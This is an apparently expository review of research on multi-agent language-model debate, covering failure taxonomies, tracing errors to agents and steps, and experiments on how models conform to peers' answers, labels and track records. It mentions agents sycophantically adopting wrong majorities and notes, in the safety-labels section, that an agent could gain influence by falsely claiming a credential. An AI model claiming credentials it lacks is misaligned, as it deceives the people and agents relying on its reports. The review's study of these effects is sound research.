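Of all debates, 44.2% ended with a wrong answer. In about eleven out of twelve of these, the majority had been wrong before the agents read each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues emphasise failures of recovery over first-round mistakes, but the figures also allow the opposite emphasis, since a vote without discussion would have failed on the same questions. The clearest candidates for harm from interaction are the 3.6% of debates in which a correct majority was lost. On the ethics questions, such reversals made up nearly a third of all failures.

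The MedQA row looks odd because the majority was right at the start in only 7% of debates, yet 63% ended correctly. In half of the MedQA debates, at least one agent gave no answer at some point, so the majorities counted as wrong probably include groups that had not yet settled on an answer. If so, the table overstates both how often groups start with a wrong answer and how often they correct one.

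Agents that started with the right answer but were in the minority were usually overruled. This happened in 13.5% of all debates, while in 5.8% such a minority was followed by a correct final answer. The figures were 11.4% and 7.9% with three agents, and 17.7% and 2.5% with seven. A lone dissenter is a third of a three-agent team but only a seventh of a seven-agent team, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that conformity grows with group size. A vote on the opening answers would have overruled all of these minorities, so the debates that ended correctly are evidence in favour of discussion.

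### What a collection of debates leaves out

In a debate, all agents usually answer the same question and receive one another's answers, so they have little to withhold. Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates. This is weak evidence of how often it occurs in a programming team whose members each see different files. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not represent software development, long tasks with many tools, or agents that interact mainly through shared files and memory. Failures of planning or of keeping track of a project's state may be more common in those settings.

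The frequencies also depend on how the researchers separated the labels. They applied "sycophancy", which includes deferring to a majority instead of evaluating its claim, to one debate, and "social convergence without verification", which includes agreeing because others agree, to 1,053. Both labels describe behaviour close to conformity, so a reader who looked up only the first would conclude that agents almost never defer to their peers. However, it is impossible to tell from a transcript alone why an agent changed its answer.

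To validate the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. Of the problems they described in their own words, 98.1% fitted one of the six parent categories. The automatic labels for those categories had an F1 score of 0.91, which combines how many assigned labels are correct with how many correct labels the system finds. A high score is easier to reach here because failed debates have so many labels in common. If the categories were as common in the sample as in the whole collection, assigning the five most common ones to every debate without reading it would score about 0.77.

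### Warning before an error occurs

Pitre and colleagues used the 304 paired debates to test whether a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, could predict an error one round before it began. The model's inputs are 40 features of the agents' answers and stated confidence, not the text of their messages. These features include how evenly the group is split and how many agents have just changed their answers.

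For premature consensus, the program gave a timely warning in 69% of affected debates, and 60% of its warnings were correct. It classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a program that never warned. For disagreements that the group failed to resolve on their merits, it classified 58% correctly, only three points more than the program that never warned. It did best at identifying groups that failed to recover after an agent declined to answer, with 89% of debates classified correctly, compared with 69%. But a rule that warned whenever an agent declined was nearly as good. It gave a warning in 92% of affected debates, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

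Only simple warning rules achieved the very high recall (catching nearly all errors) promised in the paper's introduction. One such rule, warning whenever agents disagreed, caught 97% of cases of premature consensus but gave so many false alarms that it classified only 46% of debates correctly.

Inconsistent labels limit how accurately any program can warn of premature consensus. When the annotating model labelled premature consensus twice under nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62. Even a correct warning may not be useful, because debates with premature consensus were about as likely to end right as wrong. Stopping them all would interrupt many groups that were heading for the correct answer. Pitre and colleagues suggest responding to a warning by checking the evidence, but did not test whether this would improve the final answers.

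### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A taxonomy describes what kind of mistake occurred, but to repair a team, a developer also needs to know which agent made the mistake and when. Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark for this task, with 184 failures in which three experts had identified the earliest decisive error. The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, because they often had to retrace an agent's work. For instance, if an agent had failed to find a fact online, they visited the same websites to see whether the fact was there.

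Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. On Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of five agents that produces long traces, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

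Later methods have improved on these results but are still not reliable. *DCFA*, from 2026, has a model list suspicious steps and graph the dependencies between steps. The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error, then examines the steps connected to it and estimates how correcting each would change the outcome.

| Method and model | Short traces (average 8.7 steps) | Long traces (average 51.6 steps) |
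|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-5 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| Step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| *DCFA*, GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| *DCFA*, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 53.2% | 22.4% |

The percentages show how often each method found the exact step. The best result on long traces, 24.1%, is 14 correct answers out of 58. That is well above the roughly 2% expected from random guessing in a 50-step trace, but a developer using the method would still look at the wrong step about three times out of four. The method is also given the correct answer to the original task, which developers have when they test a system on known problems but usually not when it fails in use.

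One of the long traces shows why the task is difficult. A team had to find the missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-search agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 another agent invented a solution based on them. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. *DCFA* selects step 12 because correcting it appears to reduce the failure most, while correcting step 8 or 9 would help but not be enough.

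Steps 8 and 9 matter most for studying how the error spread, because that is where one agent's incomplete result became another's premise. A single label on step 12 leaves this out. The method also does not rerun the team with the step corrected, so the verdict relies on a model's estimate of what would have happened.

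## What conformity is in a language model

When an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, the trace records the change but not the reason. Psychologists studying people in the 1950s had the same problem, and researchers who test language models have borrowed their experiments.

### The experiments on people

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known conformity experiments. In each group, seven to nine young men said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The one real subject sat near the end of the row and answered after hearing most of the others. People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group was wrong, the 123 subjects chose its answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

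A single opponent had little effect, with an error rate of 3.6%. Two opponents raised the rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger groups raised it little further. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their previous level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid subjects for right answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that accounts of these experiments dwell on the third of answers that followed the group and neglect the rest. It adds that the artificial task may have left some subjects unsure of the answer and led them to use the others' answers as information.

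Some subjects said they yielded because they had concluded that the majority was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. A person under informational influence accepts what others say as evidence about reality, while a person under normative influence conforms to what others expect.

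Deutsch and Gerard then seated students behind partitions, where they saw the others' supposed answers only as lights on a panel. Over 24 rigged trials, these students made an average of 5.9 errors that matched the group's, compared with 7.1 for students who sat face to face. Most of the effect therefore remained without anyone watching, although some students did not realise that their answers were anonymous. When the researchers promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average behind the partitions rose to 12.5. Copying a wrong answer could only hurt the group's chances, but 7 of the 15 students mentioned feeling obliged to the others.

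This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. A model has no standing in a group to lose, though it learned to write from people who do, and its explanation for switching answers may not describe the cause. The definition of conformity therefore covers both kinds of influence and requires only that an agent switches to an answer because its peers endorse it. It excludes an agent that switches because a peer's argument is convincing, since the argument would have worked without the peer's endorsement.

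### The standard test

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a typical version of the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answers a question alone. It then gets the question again with seven peer responses, which all choose the same wrong option, and the researchers count how often it switches from its own answer to that option. Across nine sets of questions, one of them a written version of the line task, the rate averaged 13.3% when the peers had no stated identity. One small model reached 40.8%, and none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

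The test counts only switches to the peers' option as conformity. If a model answers A on its own, and then C after its peers answer B, it has changed its answer without adopting theirs. This check is impossible on a question with two options, because a model that disagrees with its peers can only change to their answer.

Some researchers measure agreement instead. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Conformity Index" as the share of agents that hold the majority's verdict, so seven agents that reach the same verdict independently get the highest score. A formula sets how much weight each agent gives to its own verdict and how much to its neighbours'. In the decentralised teams, the index averaged between 0.58 and 0.65 when agents gave all the weight to their neighbours' verdicts, and between 0.68 and 0.83 when they gave it all to their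 own. Since the index was higher for independent agents than for followers, it does not measure conformity as defined here.

### Second thoughts, chance and persuasion

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may have corrected its own mistake on a second look, may have been persuaded by a peer's argument, or may give different answers from run to run whatever it reads. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*.

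Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answered 4,900 exam questions from a set called MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, even at the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. On 1,040 of these questions, each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time:

- it reconsidered without any information about its peers;
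- it saw the other four copies' answers;
- it saw their answers and their reasoning.

This produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it without peers, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the answers alone | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
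| Changed in some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases in the second row strict conformity. They make up 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer without peers. A researcher without the no-peer control would have counted all 2,436 changes made after seeing peers' answers as conformity, about two and a half times as many. More than half of those changes came from agents that also changed their answer without peers.

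Even 960 may be too many, because an unstable agent can keep its answer in the single control run and change it by chance in the run with peers. In the published counts, the agent changed its answer only after seeing its peers' answers in 1,094 cases, and only in the control in 581. If the peers made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The surplus of 513 cases, or 9.9% of the total, may understate the peers' influence, since some of the 581 agents may have kept their answer in the run with peers because a peer shared it.

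A further experiment gives much cleaner evidence that peers influence an agent's answer. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent had answered wrongly and kept that answer when it saw no peers, then varied only the answers attributed to four peers. The agent ended up right in 5.6% of cases when none of the four answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The agents saw no arguments, so they were responding to the answers themselves.

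In the 37% of cases where the model changed its answer without peers, it sometimes reconsidered and sometimes varied by chance. The researchers asked each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, three times with identical wording, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. When they showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. When they asked it to reconsider, it changed 16.7%, so a small difference in wording can nearly double the rate. Both rates are well below 37%, partly because the main experiment used only questions on which the copies already disagreed, and answers to those are likely to be the least stable.

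Persuasion is also difficult to isolate. In the 487 cases in which only reasoning changed the answer, 146 agents went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. A switch after reading an argument also doesn't show that the argument's content caused the switch. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues chose cases on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had one peer present the same wrong answer in four ways.

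| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| The answer and generic text that did not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% |

Adding text that only resembled reasoning to a peer's answer made GPT-4o more likely to follow the peer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. An argument about the question itself had the greatest effect on both models. These arguments were also longer than the other messages, so their content may not explain the whole difference. The percentages do not measure how often models adopt wrong answers in ordinary debates, because of how the researchers chose the cases.

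### Misleading and correcting

Conformity can correct a model's answer as well as spoil it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared these two effects on 2,500 multiple-choice questions, using four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six invented peers without reasons, and answered again. In the mixed group, which served as the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one.

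| Peers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 62.9% | |
| All gave the right answer | | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the rate at which models abandoned a right answer for a wrong one rose by 47 points, whereas unanimous right answers from peers raised the rate of switching from wrong to right by only 19 points.

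Much of this gap comes from the baseline. The right answer already has three of the six votes in the mixed group, which helps models keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right. Yet relative to the baseline, its harmful revision rose by 91 points and its beneficial revision by 43. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, with harmful revision rising by 10 points and beneficial revision by 16.

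The gap is much smaller when the rates under unanimous peers are compared directly, at 62.9% against 51.5%. Part of the remaining gap is probably because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The definitions also matter, because a change from the right answer to any wrong one counts as harmful, while a beneficial change has to reach the one right answer. Random changes therefore do more harm than good, and they may well be common, since the models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

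A fairer comparison uses only the questions that a model first got wrong. On these, models adopted their peers' answer 56.8% of the time when the peers were unanimously wrong and about half the time when they were unanimously right, so being right gave the peers no visible advantage.

The models' first answers stayed in the conversation, which may have made the models less likely to switch. Deutsch and Gerard found that students in the face-to-face version of their experiment made 1.7 errors instead of 7.1 when they wrote down their own answer before seeing the others'. Models may behave differently, but results from tests that show a model its first answer may not be comparable with results from tests that hide it.

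When at least one peer had the right answer, real copies of GPT-4o corrected a wrong answer more often than they gave up a right one. Hao and colleagues considered only agents that had kept their answer without seeing their peers' answers, and adjusted for how many peers shared that answer. After seeing the peers' answers, agents that were right switched to a wrong answer in 24.4% of cases, while agents that were wrong and had at least one right peer switched to the right answer in 33.1%. In 49% of the cases where an agent was wrong and had kept its answer, all four peers were wrong too, so none of them could correct it.

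### When deferring is rational

An agent that follows its peers may be using evidence well. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that three uncertain judges who agree can be more reliable than one. Whether they are more reliable depends on how accurate each judge is and whether the judges reached their answers separately.

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y. A model is 70% sure of X, and answers it gives with that confidence are right 70% of the time. Three peers, each right 60% of the time, all answer Y. A peer has a 60% chance of answering Y if Y is right and a 40% chance if X is right, so each independent answer of Y multiplies the odds on X by 0.4/0.6. If the peers are independent of one another and of the model,

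odds on X = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6)³ = 0.69.

This corresponds to a probability of 41%, so the model should switch, even though it is more reliable than any one of its peers. With only two such peers, its confidence in X would be 51%, and it should keep its answer.

Now suppose that the three peers all repeat one source, which is itself right 60% of the time. Their answers then count as one piece of evidence:

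odds on X = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.56.

The model's confidence falls only to 61%, so it should keep X. The messages are the same in both cases, but the right response depends on where they came from.

A model will often not know whether its peers are independent. Unanimity should make it more suspicious, because peers that repeat one source always agree, whereas three independent peers of this quality usually split. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, the model thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the peers share a source. The probability that all three answer Y is then

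- if Y is right: (5/6) × 0.6³ + (1/6) × 0.6 = 0.28;
- if X is right: (5/6) × 0.4³ + (1/6) × 0.4 = 0.12.

The odds on X become (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.12 / 0.28) = 1, so the two answers are equally likely. If the model assigns a probability above one in six to a shared source, it should keep X.

Some of Asch's subjects suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, but went along with them anyway. If they were right, they should have given the group's answer only as much weight as one person's.

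In the standard test, the researcher makes the peers give wrong answers, and the model has no information that would reveal this. Switching to their answer is an error, but it may still be reasonable given the model's input. A model that never switches gets a perfect score, but it would also ignore three independent peers in the example above. To test whether a model defers sensibly, researchers would have to include in its input how accurate the peers are and whether they worked separately, then check whether its switching rate changes accordingly.

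### What a switching rate shows

A switching rate, compared with a control, shows how much peers' messages change a model's answers under particular conditions. Without a control, even the direction of the effect can be unclear. In tests by Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered them without seeing its peers' answers, and 48% when it saw them. Seeing its peers' answers therefore made it change less often, although the 48% rate by itself would have suggested strong conformity.

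A lower switching rate is also not necessarily an improvement. Qu and colleagues added a final step in which the models reviewed the conversation and revised their answer if necessary. Including runs in which one peer had a senior job title, this step cut the rate of harmful revision when peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut the rate of beneficial revision when they were unanimously right from 52.7% to 33.4%. Hao and colleagues tried to discourage switching in the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted it was most likely. The agents adopted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

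Individual switches can also cancel out when a group votes. Over the 4,900 questions in the main experiment, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong, and the whole procedure used 57% more tokens.

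## Which peers a model follows

How often a model conforms to its peers depends partly on the peers. In the test by Soffer and colleagues, each of the 12 models faced only questions that it had already answered correctly on its own. When seven unidentified peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average. The researchers then varied how many peers agreed and what information the models had about them.

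### How many peers agree

In Asch's first experiments, published in 1951, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested language models for the same effect by having up to five of the seven peers answer correctly. The table shows how often models still adopted the wrong answer, averaged over eight sets of questions.

| Peers who were right, out of seven | Small models (3–4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27–72 billion) |
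|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One ally made no detectable difference to conformity on average. The four large models conformed slightly less, but five of the others conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rose by 9.6 percentage points. Soffer and colleagues conclude that small and medium models give up the wrong answer only once it is outnumbered. That is roughly right, although much of the fall in conformity comes at three allies, when four of the seven peers are still wrong. The copies of GPT-4o that Hao and colleagues tested also responded to how many peers were right. Corrections increased by far the most when that number rose from one to two out of four.

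Ignoring a lone ally isn't necessarily a mistake, and even conforming more can be rational. Take the two-option example from the previous section, in which a model is 70% sure of X, each independent peer is right 60% of the time, and there is a one-in-six chance that all the peers repeat one source. If seven peers answer Y,

odds on X = (0.7 / 0.3) × (5/6 × 0.4⁷ + 1/6 × 0.4) / (5/6 × 0.6⁷ + 1/6 × 0.6) = 1.29.

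The model's confidence in X is 56%, so it should keep its answer, because seven identical answers probably come from one source. If one of the seven answers X instead, the peers cannot all be repeating the same source. The dissenter cancels out one of the six others, which leaves five independent answers in favour of Y:

odds on X = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6)⁵ = 0.31.

Its confidence in X is now 24%, so it should switch to Y, even though it has gained an ally. The experiment doesn't show that any model reasons this way, but it also doesn't show that the models that conformed more reasoned incorrectly. Asch's subjects could see which line was right, so an ally may have given them courage more than information.

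Because there were always seven peers, these figures also don't reveal whether seven unanimous peers sway a model more than three would.

### Group labels and allies

In their main experiment, Soffer and colleagues added a sentence to the model's instructions assigning it to a group, and put a group label beside each peer's answer. In one version, the groups were called Blue and Green, with no explanation. In another, the model was told it was an AI assistant, and its peers were labelled as other AI assistants or as human participants. In the third, the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, such as Qwen, or as GPT models. When there was an ally, it replaced one of the seven wrong peers.

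| Group of the wrong peers | Labels | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Colours | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| | AI or human | 17.4% | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| | Model family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| | *Average* | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other | Colours | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| | AI or human | 11.8% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| | Model family | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
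| | *Average* | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Without an ally, models adopted the wrong answer in 16.7% of trials when the peers shared their group and 7.6% when they did not. The 9.1-point gap is better evidence of a group effect than a comparison of either figure with the neutral 13.3%, because the neutral prompt lacks the sentence about groups. People react in the same direction but more strongly. Soffer and colleagues modelled their design on a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's group and fell to 8% when it did not.

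The largest drop, to 4.2%, came from the colours, which carry no information about who is likely to be right. Assigning the model to Green instead of Blue changed the results by less than a percentage point. The drop looks like an improvement only because the peers were always wrong. A model that discounts Green peers would probably also ignore them when they are right, but the experiment could not detect this because the models already knew the answers.

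Human majorities were an exception, as models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to take human input seriously, or that the models may have assumed the unlabelled peers were human.

A peer who gave the right answer had no detectable effect if it belonged to the same group as the wrong peers, but one from the opposite group moved models further towards their own group. When a Blue model faced a Blue majority, one Green peer with the right answer raised conformity from 16.4% to 22.5%. When the majority was Green, one Blue peer with the right answer lowered it from 4.2% to 2.2%. Conformity also rose, from 17.4% to 20.0%, when a human gave the right answer against six AI assistants. This increase only just reached statistical significance, and there was no correction for the many comparisons made.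 Soffer and colleagues give the example of a human reviewer who objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved.

The ally's label may matter more than the ally's answer. When all seven peers are Blue, the labels do not distinguish between them, but a single Green peer draws attention to the division. Testing this explanation would require an outsider who repeats the majority's wrong answer, and the outsider in this experiment always dissented. Most of the label effects shrank or disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

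### Safety labels

A label that sounded like a qualification influenced the model more than a colour did. Soffer and colleagues described peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version and as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in another. In some conditions they told the model that it had the safety label itself, in others that it lacked the label, and in the rest they told it nothing about its own status. The table averages the results from the two versions.

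| What the model was told about itself | Wrong peers with the label | The same, with an ally who lacks it | Wrong peers without the label | The same, with an ally who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the label | 23.5% | 35.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 28.6% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Lacks the label | 18.9% | 23.8% | 11.8% | 7.4% |

When the model was told nothing about itself, it followed wrong peers about three times as often if they had the safety label. The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, occurred when the model and six wrong peers had the label but the one correct peer did not.

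Models that were told they lacked the label still followed labelled peers more often than peers who also lacked it (18.9% versus 11.8%). Soffer and colleagues conclude that credentials outweigh group membership, but the result depends on the label's wording. The rates were 22.9% and 12.0% when the label was "audited", but only 14.9% and 11.6% when it was "aligned".

A safety audit is weak evidence that an agent can answer a physics question, and the models could not check that an audit had taken place. In a real team, an agent that writes its own description could gain influence by claiming a credential it lacks. Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend authenticating messages outside the model.

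### Track record

In a team that works together for some time, an agent can also judge its peers by their earlier answers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, simulated this with a quiz. They first recorded each model's own answers. They then showed it a history of earlier rounds in which its peers had agreed with it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, followed by a new question with the peers' answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B at the two extremes:

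| Peers' agreement with the model in earlier rounds | Right answers kept when peers gave the most plausible wrong answer | Right answers kept when peers gave the least plausible wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected when peers gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| 100% | 54.0% | 51.2% | 72.5% |

A history of agreement made the model more willing to follow its peers, but this did more harm than good. The model kept 22.4 points fewer of its right answers when peers backed the least plausible alternative, and it corrected only 5.4 points more of its wrong answers. The model resisted implausible answers better than plausible ones when its peers had always disagreed with it, but not when they had always agreed.

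The peers' record, which the paper calls "trust", measures their agreement with the model, not their accuracy. The history did not include the correct answers, so a peer that had repeated all the model's mistakes would have a perfect record. The later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses "rapport" instead, which fits better.

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. If a model got 70% of the earlier questions right, a peer that always agreed with it also got 70% right, and one that never agreed got at most 30% right, so it makes sense to listen more to the first peer. The small effect of a bad record is harder to justify. Qwen2.5-14B abandoned about a third of its right answers after seeing answers from peers that had disagreed with it in every earlier round. The peers may not have caused these changes, because there was no control in which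 the model answered again without them. An experiment to test the effect of reliability itself would show the model which past answers were right, and vary the peers' accuracy separately from their agreement with the model.

### Position in the team

Topology decides whose answers an agent reads, and software can also set how much weight those answers get. Han and colleagues combined the two in teams of seven agents that judged whether 448 claims checked by the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. Each agent gives a verdict, v, which is 0 for true and 1 for false, and a confidence, p, between 0 and 1. A formula then computes the agent's support for "false":

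s = [α × p × v + (1 − α) × Σ(pⱼ × vⱼ)] / [α × p + (1 − α) × Σpⱼ],

where the sums run over the agent's neighbours, the peers whose messages it receives. If s is at least 0.5, the agent's verdict becomes "false". At α = 0 the formula counts only the neighbours, and at α = 1 only the agent itself.

Suppose an agent answers "true" with confidence 0.8, and each of its two neighbours answers "false" with confidence 0.6:

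- With α = 0.5, s = (0.5 × 1.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.60, and the agent switches to "false".
- With α = 0.75, s = (0.25 × 1.2) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2) = 0.33, and it keeps "true".
- With α = 0.75 and six such neighbours, s = (0.25 × 3.6) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 3.6) = 0.60, and it switches.

The formula sums the neighbours' influence rather than averaging it, so an agent with more neighbours gives less weight to itself at the same α. Evidence from live debates gives some support to weighting by confidence. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether the sender was confident and disagreed partly predicted which messages would lead to a correction.

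In decentralised teams of GPT-4o agents with α = 0.75, increasing each agent's neighbours from two to six cut the average time to reach unanimity from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. Accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, but this gain may be smaller than the standard errors, which Han and colleagues put at under nine points. They also found more confident errors in highly connected teams and in those with a low α.

In centralised teams, six agents reported to a hub, which alone made the final decision. A GPT-4o hub was right 69% of the time when only its peers' verdicts counted, 77% when only its own verdict counted, and 82% when the two were combined at α = 0.75. In teams that mixed two models, the hub agreed more with agents that ran on its own model. A GPT-4o hub matched 87% of the verdicts from GPT-4o agents and 74% of those from GPT-3.5 agents. Han and colleagues call this a bias towards the same model,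 but two copies of one model would agree more often than two different models even if neither read the other's verdict.

α does not measure how independent the agents are, because they also read their neighbours' verdicts and reasons in the prompt and could change their own verdict before the formula was applied. Even at α = 1, GPT-4o teams in which every agent read all the others became unanimous in 2.9 rounds on average, which would be hard to explain if the agents had ignored one another.

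In one failure described by Han and colleagues, seven agents judged the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly called it false, with confidences between 0.59 and 0.63, and three called it true, with confidences between 0.55 and 0.58. By the third round, all seven called it true, with confidences of at least 0.71. The formula, applied to the opening answers, leaves all four correct verdicts unchanged at every value of α, so the four agents must have changed their own verdicts during the discussion. Two of them eventually cited the idea that spiders head for the nearest cover, and another cited the accumulated reports in favour of the claim.

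### Copies and mixed teams

In a team of copies of one model, the number of peers who agree, their track record and the topology can all affect which peers an agent follows. Track record may be especially misleading because copies often give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Agents that remember earlier rounds would then build up a history of agreement that reflects their shared training as much as their accuracy.

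Differences between model families, or between humans and AI, can affect which peers a model follows only in mixed teams. A safety label that only some members have can matter in a team of copies of one model only if a developer gives the copies different labels. The colour groups exist only in the prompt, so a developer could produce a similar effect in a team of copies by dividing it into named groups.

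Soffer et al. and Song et al. both used scripted peers, so they measured only how one model responds to messages. Soffer et al. point out that a model receives only text, so it cannot tell a scripted answer from the same answer written by a live agent.

How often live peers would put a model under such pressure depends on which models they are. If a model can answer a question, seven copies of it usually can too, so they would rarely all give the same wrong answer. Seven copies of a different model might, if that model tends to make a particular mistake on the question. The situation in the test is therefore more likely to arise in mixed teams, where the peers may also carry labels that set them apart.

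## When debate makes answers worse

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, the 2023 paper that introduced multi-agent debate, reported that it beat a single model on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Later researchers compared debate with a vote on the agents' opening answers, and often found that debate added nothing or made the answers worse.

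Part of the disagreement comes from how a program extracts the final answer from an agent's text. *Debate or Vote* compares debate with voting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using copies of the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. With the 2023 paper's rules for extracting answers, two rounds of debate scored 75.3% and a vote scored 67.0%. When the researchers told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. The old rules had marked many right answers as wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than the debate's.

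### What discussion does to a vote

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. Each team debated 100 questions from each of three sets for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times. The sets included CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU, which consists of exam questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that a majority vote got right before and after the debate.

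| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
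| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On average, it fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K. Many individual changes are no larger than their standard errors, which reach 3.9 points.

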